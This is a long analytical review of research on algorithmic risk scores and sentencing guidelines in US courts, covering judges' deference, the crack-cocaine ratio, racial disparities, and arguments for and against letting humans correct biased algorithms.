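Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to make people use the advice more. Telling them after each case whether the defendant had reoffended made no difference, and neither did paying them for correct answers, but paying them to follow the advice worked. This fits Albright's view that incentives matter as well as information, although a small payment is a crude substitute for the pressures on a judge.

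None of these experiments shows how often judges defer in court. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) cautions that lay participants lack experts' knowledge and usually make predictions instead of decisions. Green and Chen reply that judges show many of the same biases as other people. The experiments are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but a judge who has handled thousands of cases may have firmer views that a score is less likely to change.

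### Written warnings about a score's limits

In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court required COMPAS scores to come with written warnings about the tool's limits. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested whether such warnings work. They gave 50 past cases to 878 Americans who had served on juries or had other jury experience.

A summary by Max Planck Law, a network of German research institutes, reports that the warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence but not their bail decisions. Participants did not get better at identifying the people who later reoffended. Plainer language did not help, and neither did telling them how inaccurate the predictions were.

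Only the combination of strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers made participants follow the advice less. This was harmful, because they tended to reject the advice when it was closer to the truth.

A general warning helps a judge little because it does not identify the wrong scores. If she trusts every score a little less, she also discounts the correct ones. A note that a particular score relies on a disputed conviction would give her something to check.

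### Why court data show little over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on algorithms. They point to the frequent overrides in Dane County, in Virginia and in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, and to the declining influence of Virginia's tool. They also cite a review by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts and other agencies adopted risk assessment. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

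This is good evidence that judges do not simply approve whatever the algorithm recommends. It is compatible with Albright's large effect, because a recommendation can change many decisions without changing most of them. In Kentucky, an increase of 15 points from 31% means judges still refused the lenient recommendation in about half the cases.

The evidence does not rule out automation bias in cases where judges follow the algorithm. Suppose a printout leads a judge to change 60 of 1,000 decisions. In 30, she corrects her own mistake, and in the other 30 she accepts a mistake by the algorithm. Her total errors stay the same, so a trial like Dane County's would show no effect, even though she accepted bad advice as readily as good advice. To detect this, researchers have to look separately at cases where the recommendation was wrong.

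Averages can also hide differences between judges. The American Constitution Society's brief describes "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed the tools. A modest statewide effect could come from a few judges who nearly always follow the tools and many who ignore them.

Deference may also vary between professions. Albright cites Hausman (2024), who found that releases by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall. Still, the contrast with Pennsylvania's judges, who ignored their sentencing tool, is large. One plausible reason, which the studies do not test, is that agency employees answer to the managers who chose the tool, whereas judges are used to deciding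 for themselves.

It would be unethical to give judges false scores to test whether they notice, but clerical mistakes sometimes provide a similar test. Albright describes work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) on errors in calculating recommendations under advisory sentencing guidelines. Some mistakenly high or low recommendations affected the actual sentences, even though the judges had the case in front of them and were free to depart from the guidelines.

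## Binding sentencing guidelines, a formula judges could not correct

From 1987 to 2005, United States federal judges had to follow a sentencing formula in most cases. People wrote the formula, and courts applied it by hand. Its history shows what can happen when a rule contains an error and judges have almost no power to correct it.

### Why Congress wanted a formula

Before the guidelines, a federal judge could choose any sentence within very wide limits, such as zero to twenty years. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites a 1974 study in which the same defendant would have received three years from one judge and twenty from another. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, called such unchecked powers "terrifying and intolerable".

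In 1984 Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, to write guidelines that would reduce these differences. For most crimes the Commission started from past practice, using data that included 10,000 presentence reports, and then adjusted the results.

The guidelines modestly reduced the differences between judges. According to research that Yang summarises, the expected difference between two judges' sentences in 25 cities fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The drop in months was proportionally smaller because the average sentence had grown. Another study found that the choice of judge explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% afterwards. Most of the variation therefore had other causes, and the gap between three and twenty years was an extreme case.

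### One case through the table

The guidelines place each case in a table. The row is the offence level, from 1 to 43, which depends on the crime and on facts such as the weight of drugs or the defendant's role. The column is one of six criminal history categories. The cell where they meet gives a range of months in prison.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007) sets out a full guidelines calculation. Derrick Kimbrough pleaded guilty in Virginia to three drug charges and to possessing a gun in connection with drug trafficking. He was responsible for 56 grams of crack cocaine and 92.1 grams of powder cocaine.

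1. The drug weights gave an offence level of 32.
2. Kimbrough had testified falsely at his codefendant's trial, which raised the level to 34.
3. His record put him in criminal history category II.
4. The cell for level 34 and category II gave 168 to 210 months.
5. The gun charge added a fixed 60 months, for a total of 228 to 270 months, or 19 to 22.5 years.

While the guidelines were binding, judges had to sentence within the range unless the case met a permitted ground for a departure (a sentence outside the range). A judge's belief that the formula was unjust was not a permitted ground.

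### The 100-to-1 ratio

Crack is made by dissolving powder cocaine and baking soda in boiling water. The active ingredient is the same, though smoking crack gives a faster and more intense high. In 1986 Congress set mandatory minimums (the shortest prison terms a judge may impose) for drug dealing. Five grams of crack or 500 grams of powder meant at least five years, and 50 grams of crack or 5,000 grams of powder meant at least ten.

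The law covered only those two thresholds. The Commission set aside its usual method and applied the same 100-to-1 ratio to every quantity in its guidelines. The effect on Kimbrough's case was large:

| Part of the range | Actual case | Same amount of cocaine, all powder |
|---|---|---|
| Drug charges | 168 to 210 months | 37 to 46 months |
| Gun charge | 60 months | 60 months |
| Total | 228 to 270 months | 97 to 106 months |

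Sentences for crack were generally three to six times as long as those for the same weight of powder cocaine. About 85% of people convicted of federal crack offences were Black. The formula did not use race, but a court that applied it perfectly would still have produced this racial disparity.

The Commission came to regard the ratio as unjustified. It found that crack dealing involved less violence than Congress had assumed and that crack and powder did the same harm to unborn children. The ratio also undermined Congress's aim of punishing major traffickers most severely, because a street seller of crack could get a longer sentence than the wholesaler who supplied the powder.

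In 1995 the Commission proposed changing its own formula to treat the two drugs equally by weight, but Congress rejected the change. The Commission then recommended a ratio of 5 to 1 in 1997 and of no more than 20 to 1 in 2002, and Congress did not act on either. In 2007 the Commission lowered the offence levels for crack by two, which left ratios between 25 to 1 and 80 to 1.

### How power moved to prosecutors

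A binding formula gives power to whoever supplies the facts that go into it. Federal prosecutors choose the charges, and their plea agreements usually state facts, such as drug weight, that help determine the offence level. In Kimbrough's case, the gun charge alone accounted for 60 months.

Judges could reject the facts in a plea agreement, but they often had little reason or information to do so. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) cites a 1996 survey in which only 8% of judges said they looked behind plea agreements "somewhat or very frequently". About three quarters of the judges and chief probation officers in a survey that year said prosecutors had the most influence on sentences.

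Prosecutors already had wide discretion over charges, but before the guidelines, judges could respond with a lighter sentence. Under the guidelines, a prosecutor could almost promise a shorter sentence for a guilty plea and a longer one after a trial. Guilty pleas rose from 87% of federal convictions to 97% by 2004. Legal scholars call the shift of power from judges to prosecutors "hydraulic", because discretion squeezed out of one part of the system reappears in another.

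To see how prosecutors used this power, Starr and Rehavi linked the records of four federal agencies and followed cases from arrest to sentence. They compared Black and white men with the same arrest offence and similar circumstances in 2007–2009. Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring a charge with a mandatory minimum against the Black men, and the Black men's sentences were about 10% longer. Mandatory minimums explained between half and all of the difference in sentence length.

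Starr and Rehavi do not claim to have proved discrimination, since the cases may have differed in ways the records do not show. Their comparison could also understate the problem if police bias affects arrests. The guidelines were no longer binding in those years, but mandatory minimums still were, so the result supports the broader point that rigid rules make the prosecutor's choice of charge more important.

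### How judges gained the power to reject the ratio

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because facts found by a judge alone could raise a defendant's maximum sentence. The ruling did not depend on whether the formula gave good results. The Court made the guidelines advisory instead of requiring juries to find such facts. Judges still had to calculate the range but could sentence outside it.

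It was still unclear whether a judge could reject the crack ratio itself. Kimbrough's judge thought a sentence in the range would be too long and imposed 180 months. An appeals court overturned the sentence, holding that disagreement with the ratio could never justify leaving the range. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2007 and upheld the 180-month sentence. In *Spears v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) confirmed that a judge could reject the ratio purely on policy grounds, without finding anything unusual about the defendant.

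Mandatory minimums still limited how much a judge could correct. The 180-month sentence was the lowest the law allowed, with ten years required for more than 50 grams of crack and five more for the gun. It was 74 months above the top of the guideline range for powder.

Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2015) found that the Act narrowed the gap between crack and powder sentences and reduced the federal prison population, while crack use continued to fall. After this and later changes, Kimbrough's 56 grams of crack would no longer reach even level 26, which starts at 112 grams according to the Commission's *Crack Cocaine Trafficking*. In fiscal year 2025, 73% of people sentenced for trafficking crack were Black. The Commission reports 472 crack cases that year, compared with 3,054 for powder.

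### Differences between judges after Booker

Yang, who later worked on the bail studies with Angelova and Dobbie, measured how much a sentence depended on the judge, using courthouses that assign cases to judges at random. Her 2013 draft covers more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014), covers almost 400,000.

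In the draft, Yang compares an average judge with one who is one standard deviation harsher, which means harsher than roughly five out of six judges. The harsher judge's sentences were 2.6 months longer before *Booker* and 5.3 months longer after *Kimbrough* and *Gall*, a ruling from the same month that limited appeal courts' review of sentences. Random assignment is strong evidence that the judges caused these differences. The timing of the increase is consistent with the rulings having caused it, but random assignment cannot prove that they did.

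Yang also describes a study of ten judges in Boston. Before *Booker*, they sentenced below the guideline range in about 16% of cases. Afterwards, some kept to that rate, while others did so in as many as 53% of cases.

Larger differences between judges do not necessarily mean worse sentences. Suppose the guidelines recommend 168 months for a crack offence that deserves 100. If two judges both impose 168, each sentence is 68 months too long. If one judge rejects the ratio and imposes 100 instead, the difference between their sentences rises from zero to 68 months, but the average error falls from 68 months to 34. Yang's figures cannot separate corrections like this from differences that reflect only how severe each judge is.

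In a 2010 survey by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, 75% of judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, while 3% chose the binding guidelines. Judges also continued to use the formula. According to the Commission, 51.5% of sentences in the 2025 fiscal year were within the guideline range, up from 41.9% in 2022. Another 31.2% were variances, in which the judge leaves the range because of the general purposes of sentencing.

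### Whether racial gaps grew

The Commission reported that racial disparity rose sharply after *Booker*. Among men with similar recommended sentences, Black men received longer sentences than white men by 5.5% in the period before *Booker*, 15.2% between *Booker* and *Kimbrough*, and 19.5% from *Kimbrough* to September 2011.

Starr and Rehavi argue that this comparison is misleading because prosecutors help to determine the recommended sentence. Suppose a Black man and a white man commit the same crime, but the prosecutors' charges lead to a recommendation of 60 months for the Black man and 50 for the white man. If the judge follows both recommendations, the Black man's sentence is ten months longer, but this gap would not show up in a study that compares only people with the same recommendation.

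Now suppose prosecutors start treating the two men alike, so both recommendations are 50 months, but the judge gives the Black man 55. The real gap has fallen to five months, yet the study reports an increase from zero to five.

Starr and Rehavi found this pattern in federal data from 2003 to 2009. The estimated gap between Black and white men's sentences depended on which facts they held constant:

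| Facts held constant | Gap in 2003 | Gap in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest offence and other facts from before the charge | 12.7 months | 10.6 months |
| Final offence level and mandatory minimum | 3.2 months | 6.5 months |
| The same, plus whether the judge departed from the range | 0.9 months | 4.2 months |

The fall in the first row could be due to chance, so the data show no clear change in the total gap. The other rows rise mainly because the racial gap in offence levels shrank by nearly one level, or about five months in an average case.

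Starr and Rehavi tried to isolate the effect of *Booker* by looking for a sudden change in sentencing just after the ruling, in five federal regions whose appeals courts had kept the guidelines in force until then. Departures jumped from about 30% of cases to about 40%, and nearly all were reductions. The racial gap in sentence length narrowed by 4 to 15 months, depending on the statistical model, but the change was statistically significant in only two of four models. When they ran the same test on twelve arbitrary dates, they found false breaks in sentence length at four of them. The result is weak evidence that *Booker* reduced disparity, but it does not support the claim that judges immediately used their freedom against Black defendants.

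*Booker* may also have affected charging. Among people charged just after the ruling, the racial gap in mandatory minimums widened by 6 to 11 percentage points. Most of the increase came in the first few months, and it then faded.

Yang's *Free at Last?* (2015), which used data on all federal defendants, found that the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew by two months after *Booker*, or 4% of the average sentence. In a 2012 draft, Yang described this as almost double the earlier gap. The gap was larger among judges appointed after *Booker*, perhaps because they had never had to follow the guidelines. Starr and Rehavi's test covered the first months after *Booker*, so it could not have detected an effect from judges appointed later, which may partly explain why their findings differ from Yang's.

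Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, concluded that judges' discretion probably reduces racial disparities and that mandatory minimums contribute to them. But according to Starr and Rehavi, they too found an increase in disparity after *Kimbrough*. The studies do not rule out a modest rise in disparity from judges' decisions, but the near-quadrupling that the Commission reported is not a reliable estimate of the effect of *Booker*.

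The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) found that Black men's sentences were 13.4% longer than similar white men's in 2017–2021. The Commission's earlier report found a gap of 19.1% for 2012–2016. The gap may not have narrowed, because the Commission changed its method between the two reports, for example by adding information about past violence. Much of the newer gap comes from the choice between prison and probation. Among people sent to prison, Black men's terms were 4.7% longer. The Commission still holds the recommended sentence constant, so these figures also leave out much of the effect of charging.

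The formula and the facts that go into it may contribute more to racial differences in sentence length than judges' departures from it. *Federal Criminal Sentencing*, a study by the research organisation RAND, examined more than half a million sentences from 2006 to 2020. Black defendants' sentences were about 19 months longer on average, and demographic factors and elements of the guidelines accounted for nearly 17 months of that difference. Those elements could reflect differences in the crimes, the prosecutors' choices or the rules themselves, so the 17 months do not measure bias in the formula.

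### How far the comparison with a risk score holds

A binding risk score would resemble the guidelines in several ways. A mistake in its weights would affect every similar case in the same direction, and a judge who recognised it could not correct it. The defendant would have to wait for a central authority to change the formula. Prosecutors could also gain influence, because some instruments count current or other pending charges, which prosecutors choose.

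But anyone could read the guidelines, so a lawyer could calculate the range for crack cocaine, repeat the calculation for powder cocaine and show the judge the difference. A lawyer could do the same with the published point system of the Public Safety Assessment, but not with COMPAS, whose developer does not release enough detail.

The process for changing the guidelines was also public. The Commission published its evidence and proposals, and Congress had to answer for rejecting them. The long delay came from political disagreement over a known problem. An agency that could recalibrate a risk score by itself might correct an error much faster, but the error might take longer to find if nobody outside the agency could inspect the formula.

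The greatest difference from a risk score is that the 100-to-1 ratio was a judgment about how serious two crimes were, not a prediction. That judgment rested partly on mistaken beliefs about crack, and the Commission did not derive the ratio from data on reoffending. Researchers can compare a risk score with later arrests, despite the problem of selective labels, but such data could not have shown how many grams of powder should count as one gram of crack.

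## Arguments for and against letting humans correct a biased algorithm

Under the binding guidelines, a federal judge who thought the crack ratio unjust could not depart from it for that reason. Some arguments imply that judges who use risk scores should be similarly constrained, leaving even a biased score alone until the people who maintain the formula repair it.

A view on whether humans should correct a biased algorithm combines answers to three separate questions: whether anyone should correct a biased result, who should do it, and whether the correction should apply to one case or to all later ones. For example, someone can want the bias removed, but not by judges.

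| Who makes the correction | In one case | In all later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Departs from the recommendation | Usually has no power over the formula |
| Court or probation staff | Remove a false conviction and recalculate the score | Change the cutoff for a high-risk label |
| Developer | Rarely deals with individual cases | Changes the facts or weights in the formula |

People make every correction in the table, including recalibration, so none of the options removes human judgment.

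### Whether human correction brings back bias

If a court adopts an algorithm because its judges are biased, letting the same judges adjust the results seems to defeat the purpose. In 2018 a post on the American legal blog Simple Justice mocked efforts to adjust algorithms' results for "re-introducing human bias into the system". The blogger had no faith in the algorithms either, but their defenders could make the same objection.

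Court data give some support to the argument against letting judges correct a biased algorithm. Virginia's judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same risk score, and most judges in a mid-Atlantic bail study made decisions less accurate by overriding the algorithm.

A biased judge can still improve on a biased score. Suppose a score overstates a Black defendant's risk by 10 percentage points. An unbiased judge would subtract all 10, while a judge with some prejudice might subtract only 4. Her estimate is still too high but more accurate than the score. If her prejudice leads her to add 4 points instead, she increases the error. A court therefore needs to know whether judges' corrections reduce the total error, which it cannot learn just from evidence that judges are biased.

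The people who recalibrate a formula can also be biased, and they have to decide which kinds of inequality to accept. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms make such choices easier to see because somebody has to specify them. This is an advantage over a judge's unspoken preferences if the developer publishes the choices.

### Whether an algorithm is easier to fix than a judge

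Imai, one of the researchers behind the Dane County trial, has remarked that an algorithm is easier to fix than a human. Mullainathan, who worked on the New York bail simulation, argues this most fully in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), where he compares two of his own studies of racial discrimination.

In one study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés. Applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews than those with Black-sounding names. The work took months, and the average result did not show which firms were at fault. It also did not suggest a remedy, since training against unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

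The later study examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers could run patient records through it and compare the results by race. They found that it measured sickness by past health spending. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it understated how ill the Black patients were. Removing the bias would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who received extra help. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype that did so.

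Mullainathan concludes that algorithmic discrimination "can be more readily discovered and more easily fixed". By contrast, a judge's corrections are spread over thousands of case files, where a pattern is hard to see. Appeals do not solve this problem, because higher courts usually defer to the original judge on such decisions.

Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, adds that abandoning a biased algorithm can leave the cause of the bias in place. Her example is a hiring tool that Amazon trained on its own past decisions. She compares blaming the tool to blaming a mirror for showing a bruise. The comparison works less well for a risk score that helps send someone to prison than for an algorithm that a company uses only to study its own decisions, because the risk score can itself cause harm.

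Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) described Mullainathan's view as the orthodoxy, though critics already argued that some decisions were too important for any algorithm. His health example was also unusually favourable, because the algorithm had an identifiable mistake, a better measure of sickness was available, and the manufacturer cooperated.

The COMPAS dispute had none of these features. It was partly about which kind of equality matters, and a technical fix cannot settle that question. A court that wanted to change the algorithm's weights would have needed help from its developer, which denied that the algorithm was biased.

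Mullainathan accepted that his argument depends on "proper regulation", which he thought the United States lacked in 2019. He called for developers to store the data used to build and test their algorithms, and for a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Manish Raghavan, who led a study of 19 companies that sell hiring software, said that a tool could recommend more people from underrepresented groups without recommending the right ones (Fortune, 2019). The fairness constraint that labeled almost everyone in the COMPAS data low risk had the same problem.

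### How long recalibration takes

A formula that predicts reoffending within two years cannot be checked against this year's cases until two years have passed. The wait is longer for people who go to prison.

A court also needs enough cases to distinguish bias from chance. Suppose a score gives each person in a group a 30% risk of reoffending, but only 20% of them reoffend. If the group has 25 people, a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five even if the score were right. With 100 people, that falls to about 2% of the time. In a small county, it could take years to collect 100 similar cases.

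While a biased algorithm is being revised, judges continue to sentence people using the old score. A person sentenced today does not benefit from next year's version unless a court reopens the case. This is the strongest argument for letting a judge correct an error she can identify now. The argument is much weaker when she knows only that the score is biased on average.

### Whether similar cases get different results

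An algorithm gives two people with identical records the same score. If judges can adjust that score, the results may depend on which judge each person gets. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers new evidence on how much results can differ between judges.

The study covered 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which lets a person leave jail without paying, and a secured bond, which requires payment. All the cases were misdemeanours serious enough to need a hearing.

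For each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees that reproduced their decisions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is under 25 or has missed court before. The researchers set aside the cases that no good tree could explain, about 18% of the total, and then found trees that matched at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Excluding those cases makes the magistrates appear to follow rules more closely than they did.

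The rules differed among the 21 magistrates. Age mattered for all of them, but being Black was among the 15 most important facts for only 12. That ranking does not show whether race itself affected the decisions, or in which direction. Two magistrates' trees gave opposite answers in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

The study measured consistency by comparing a case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. The same magistrate made the same decision in similar cases about 76% of the time, and different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time.

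Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but 50% is a doubtful benchmark because magistrates granted a personal bond in only 17.5% of cases. Two magistrates who granted bonds at that rate without reading the files would agree about 71% of the time. The 21-point gap between the two comparisons is better evidence that the choice of magistrate matters, because both start from the same cases.

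This supports the argument for limiting overrides. If these magistrates could each adjust a score by their own rule, two people with the same record and the same score would often get different results. The study did not test what happens when magistrates receive an algorithm's recommendation. Early results from Dane County suggested that a recommendation made bail more consistent, even though the Commissioner could reject it.

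The findings also weaken the claim that judges' reasoning is too opaque to correct. If a small decision tree can describe most of a magistrate's decisions, a court could show her the tree and ask whether she means to treat young people that way. Manchanda and colleagues suggest using their results for training, but nobody has yet shown that this would change how magistrates decide.

Consistency is valuable only if the shared rule is a good one, as the history of the crack ratio showed.

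### Facts the formula never sees

Manchanda and colleagues also read the hearing records for 100 of the cases that no tree could explain. They traced each case to a mistake on a form, a criminal record from outside the county, or a detail missing from the court's database.

In one case, a magistrate released a defendant who had missed court, knowing that he had been in custody elsewhere. A formula that counts missed court dates would have raised his score, and it would have treated him the same as someone who chose not to appear, whatever its weights.

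Two other cases had the same charge, assault on a family member, and similar recorded facts. In the first, a man threatened his partner and slammed a car door on her ankle. In the second, a man punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate granted a personal bond only in the first case. The two decisions look inconsistent in the database, but few people would want the same result in both.

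The researchers call such cases noise, which is reasonable because they want to find each magistrate's usual rule. For a defendant, though, the missing detail may be the most important fact in the case. The researchers also relied on magistrates' written reasons, and a person can write a respectable reason for a decision made on other grounds. Still, the sample shows that officials can examine individual corrections if courts record the reasons for them.

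An agency could add some of these facts to the formula, for example by checking whether a person was in custody on the missed date. It would first have to learn of the problem, probably from a judge or defence lawyer who noticed it in a particular case. Manchanda and colleagues argue that algorithms are easier to fix than judges, but they also say that humans are always needed to deal with wrong data and unusual circumstances.

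### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose a formula wrongly adds points for an arrest that led to no conviction, and 1,000 people have such an arrest. If the result is binding, the court treats all 1,000 too harshly. If 20 judges instead decide 50 cases each without the formula, and five make the same mistake, the court treats 250 too harshly.

A shared error does more damage before anyone discovers it because it can affect so many people. The health algorithm in Mullainathan's example affected roughly 100 million. The error is also easier to stop once discovered, since a single change to the formula would prevent it in all later cases, while the court would have to find and persuade five separate judges. Whether the easier correction makes up for the greater damage depends largely on how quickly somebody looks for the error.

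If judges in several courts override the same recommendation and record the same reason, they warn the agency of a possible problem with the algorithm long before the reoffending data arrive. Each judge can correct the case at hand while the agency investigates whether to change the formula.

Letting judges adjust scores while an agency also repairs the formula creates two risks. Suppose a score overstates women's risk by 10 percentage points, and judges have learned to subtract 10. If the agency repairs the formula without telling them, they will keep subtracting and understate women's risk by 10 points. The agency could also build judges' prejudices into every later score if it treats their overrides as correct and retrains the formula to imitate them. It should instead use overrides to find possible errors and test them against other evidence.

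### How people react to biased algorithms

Experiments suggest that people judge a machine's assessment more harshly than an identical human one. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants the same predictions about whether people would repay loans. Some participants believed a human analyst had made the predictions, and others believed a statistical model had.

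Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to understand than the human. The difference tended to grow when the predictions were biased against women. Participants rated a biased human about as favourably as an unbiased model.

People nevertheless seem less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found this in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Participants felt less outrage at an algorithm mainly because they did not think it could be motivated by prejudice. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable.

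These results are compatible, because a person can think a decision is unfair without having anyone to be angry with. If people react the same way in criminal justice, a biased risk score might attract less public pressure than a biased judge. Officials might then leave the score uncorrected even if it were easy to fix. Both sets of experiments concerned private companies, so extending the results to courts is only plausible.

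People also disagree about what a correction should do. For *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 people about hiring or bail algorithms. Participants from all groups approved of an algorithm that treated similar people equally and disapproved of one that favoured historically privileged groups.

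Participants disagreed about an algorithm that favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination. In the bail experiment, members of racial minorities rated it as highly as the equal-treatment version, while members of the racial majority rated it as badly as the discriminatory one. Telling participants about past injustice made no difference. An agency that recalibrates a score with separate cutoffs for each race should therefore expect opposition, even from people who agree that bias is wrong.

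### Whether people want a human to have the last word

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority.

Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Giving a human the final say closed this gap overall but only narrowed it among Black liberals. The overall gap closed even when the human barely examined the algorithm's recommendation. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token human review makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Public approval is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer corrects the algorithm's errors.

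Other experiments suggest that people do care about how much the human does. Langenbach's *How Does the Computerization of Decision Making Affect Perceptions of Fairness?* describes a study of policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Its procedures ranged from humans deciding alone to an algorithm whose decisions no human could overturn. Participants thought it fairest for humans to use the algorithm and remain closely involved. The difference from the court experiments may come from the settings or from how the researchers described the human's role.

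Judges may also worry that the public will blame them for an override that goes wrong. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy told participants about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the judge more when an algorithm had made a recommendation than when the judge had decided alone, by about 6% if it had recommended prison and about 9% if it had recommended probation. Both effects were small, and neither appeared in a later sample.

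On this evidence, following an algorithm's advice does not protect a judge from public blame, and rejecting it adds little blame. Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results could still be right, because judges may fear blame that the public would not assign. The experiment also covered only lenient decisions with terrible results, so it did not measure blame for needless imprisonment.

No published experiment appears to test directly whether people are reluctant to let a human correct an algorithm they know to be biased. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of 39 studies, sorted the research into four themes, none of which was this question. The later experiments on hybrid decisions come close, but their participants judged whole procedures rather than choosing how to deal with a known bias.

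Researchers could test public attitudes directly by showing all participants the same biased sentencing tool and the same evidence of its errors, then asking them whether to leave it unchanged, let judges override it, have an agency recalibrate it, or allow both corrections. Until someone runs this test, reluctance to allow such corrections is well documented as an argument among scholars and commentators, but not as a public attitude.

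## Objections to full delegation that do not depend on accuracy

Under full delegation, an algorithm's sentence takes effect with no human decision in the case. Several philosophers and legal scholars think this would be wrong, at least for serious punishments, even if the algorithm predicted reoffending better than any judge and nobody disputed its data or could tamper with its results. Their objections concern what a sentence is and who may impose one, so better predictions alone would not resolve them.

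### What performing well enough could mean

Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, asks when an algorithm would perform well enough to replace a judge. He starts with algorithms that only predict risk, and argues that even among these, the more accurate one is not always better, because one kind of mistake can be worse than the other. For example, a Covid-19 test that makes more mistakes overall can still be preferable if fewer infected people test negative and go on to meet others.

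Nobody can judge how serious a sentencing mistake is without a theory of punishment. Many theories set an upper limit on how severely the state may punish a given crime. Suppose the limit for a certain burglary is 18 months. A false prediction of reoffending that raises the sentence from 10 months to 14 adds four months. One that raises it from 16 months to 20 adds the same time but also punishes the burglar more than he deserves. To compare an algorithm's mistakes with a judge's, a court would need to know where the limit lies, and Ryberg finds no theory that sets it precisely.

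The problem is harder for an algorithm that sets the sentence itself. Ryberg rejects the obvious test, whether the algorithm gives the same sentences as judges do, because judges make mistakes. If bias leads a judge to impose eight months where she would otherwise have imposed six, an algorithm that correctly gives six would fail the test.

In his view, a better test is whether the algorithm's sentences are preferable according to the best ethical theory of punishment. But philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and most theories explain why the state may punish but not how severely. One widely shared principle, ordinal proportionality, requires heavier sentences for more serious crimes and equal sentences for equally serious ones. This rules out giving 20 months for burglary and 8 for armed robbery, but provides no basis for choosing between 8 and 20 months, respectively, and 16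 and 40, because both options rank the crimes correctly.

These points do not favour human judges, because there is no agreed standard for their sentences either. Ryberg also points out that the problem remains if the algorithm only advises. If its recommendation leads a judge to impose six months instead of eight, someone still has to say which sentence is better.

A chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, which Ryberg co-edited, describes a disagreement about how much this matters. Another contributor, Chiao, thinks courts should compare computers with current practice, not with an ideal that no court has reached. The chapter replies that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing what the goal is.

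Each side is right about some comparisons. In the experiment with legal professionals, rigged dice affected sentences, and removing that effect would be an improvement under almost every theory of punishment. But current practice cannot establish whether a burglar should serve six months or eight.

### Predicting risk and deciding how much it counts

In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, the court said that the COMPAS risk score gave the judge "more complete information". Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that information about risk does not settle how much risk should matter. There is a correct answer to whether a defendant committed the crime, but there may not be one to how long the sentence should be, because that depends on the purposes of punishment and how to balance them.

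A simple formula shows where the prediction stops. Suppose a court sets the sentence as

S = D + w × R

- S is the sentence in months.
- D is the punishment the crime deserves.
- R is the predicted chance of reoffending.
- w is the weight that the court gives to risk.

If D is 12 months and R is 0.4, the sentence is 12 months when w is 0, 16 months when w is 10, and 24 months when w is 30. Better data on reoffending can improve R but provide no information about D or w. A machine learning system could estimate D and w from past sentences, but it would then copy the judges' choices, including their mistakes, which is why Ryberg rejected matching judges as a test.

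Solove and Matsumi note that whether a person reoffends depends partly on the sentence, since prison education can make reoffending less likely and contact with other prisoners can make it more likely. A forecast that assumes two years in prison may therefore be wrong for the same person on probation.

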